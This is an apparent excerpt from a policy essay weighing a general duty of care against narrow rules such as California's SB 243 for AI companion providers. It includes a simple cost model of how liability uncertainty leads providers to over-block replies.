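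The best argument for a general duty of care is that nobody can list in advance every way a companion might hurt someone. SB 243 lists suicide, self-harm and a few kinds of sexual content, so a provider can fully comply while its characters threaten children by name. A duty of care would cover those threats once the provider had reason to expect them. It could also cover disregard and manipulation, which are hard to define in a statute and which classifiers often miss.

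The opposing argument is that a provider can't work out from the words "reasonable" and "foreseeable" what it has to build. A seven-person company can show a crisis message every time a user mentions suicide, but it may not learn whether its horror stories were reasonable until a court decides years later. Vague standards may also fail the human rights test, which requires restrictions on expression to be clear.

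Uncertainty pushes companies towards blocking too much. Let *L* be the cost to a provider of letting a harmful reply through, including the risk of a lawsuit, and *c* the cost of blocking a reply that the user wanted. A provider that wants to minimise its costs will block a reply if the probability *p* that it is harmful satisfies

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If a missed harmful reply costs a provider nine times as much as a wrongly blocked one, the provider will block any reply with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If a broad duty of care raises the ratio to 99, the provider will block any reply with more than a 1% chance, and most replies blocked near that threshold will be harmless. A narrow rule has the same effect, but only on the kinds of content it names.

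In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children AI companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging violence or self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill could lead to a total ban on children's use of such tools. His objection was fair, because any language model is foreseeably capable of a harmful reply. It is a weaker objection to a duty to take reasonable care, which a company can meet even if its model sometimes fails.

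Much therefore depends on how a legislature writes the duty. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, which gives a provider some reason to count the stories it wrongly blocks. A law could also treat a company as having taken reasonable care if it ran specified tests, published its error rates and fixed the problems it found. Small providers would then know what to do, and the tests could change to cover new harms without a new statute each time.

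Americans for Responsible Innovation may expect too much from testing alone. It suggests that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to discover, before launch, that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often failed to refer those in crisis to help. But OpenAI already had more resources for testing than any companion company, and it may have known about the weakness and launched anyway. A duty of care would change such a decision only if the penalty were large enough and the regulator were likely to notice the failure.

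The proposal protects only minors, so even a well-drafted duty would not help the adults interviewed by Eom and colleagues whose companions turned sexual or violent without warning. It would also do little for anyone harmed by a company that has since gone bankrupt, unless the law required providers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers.
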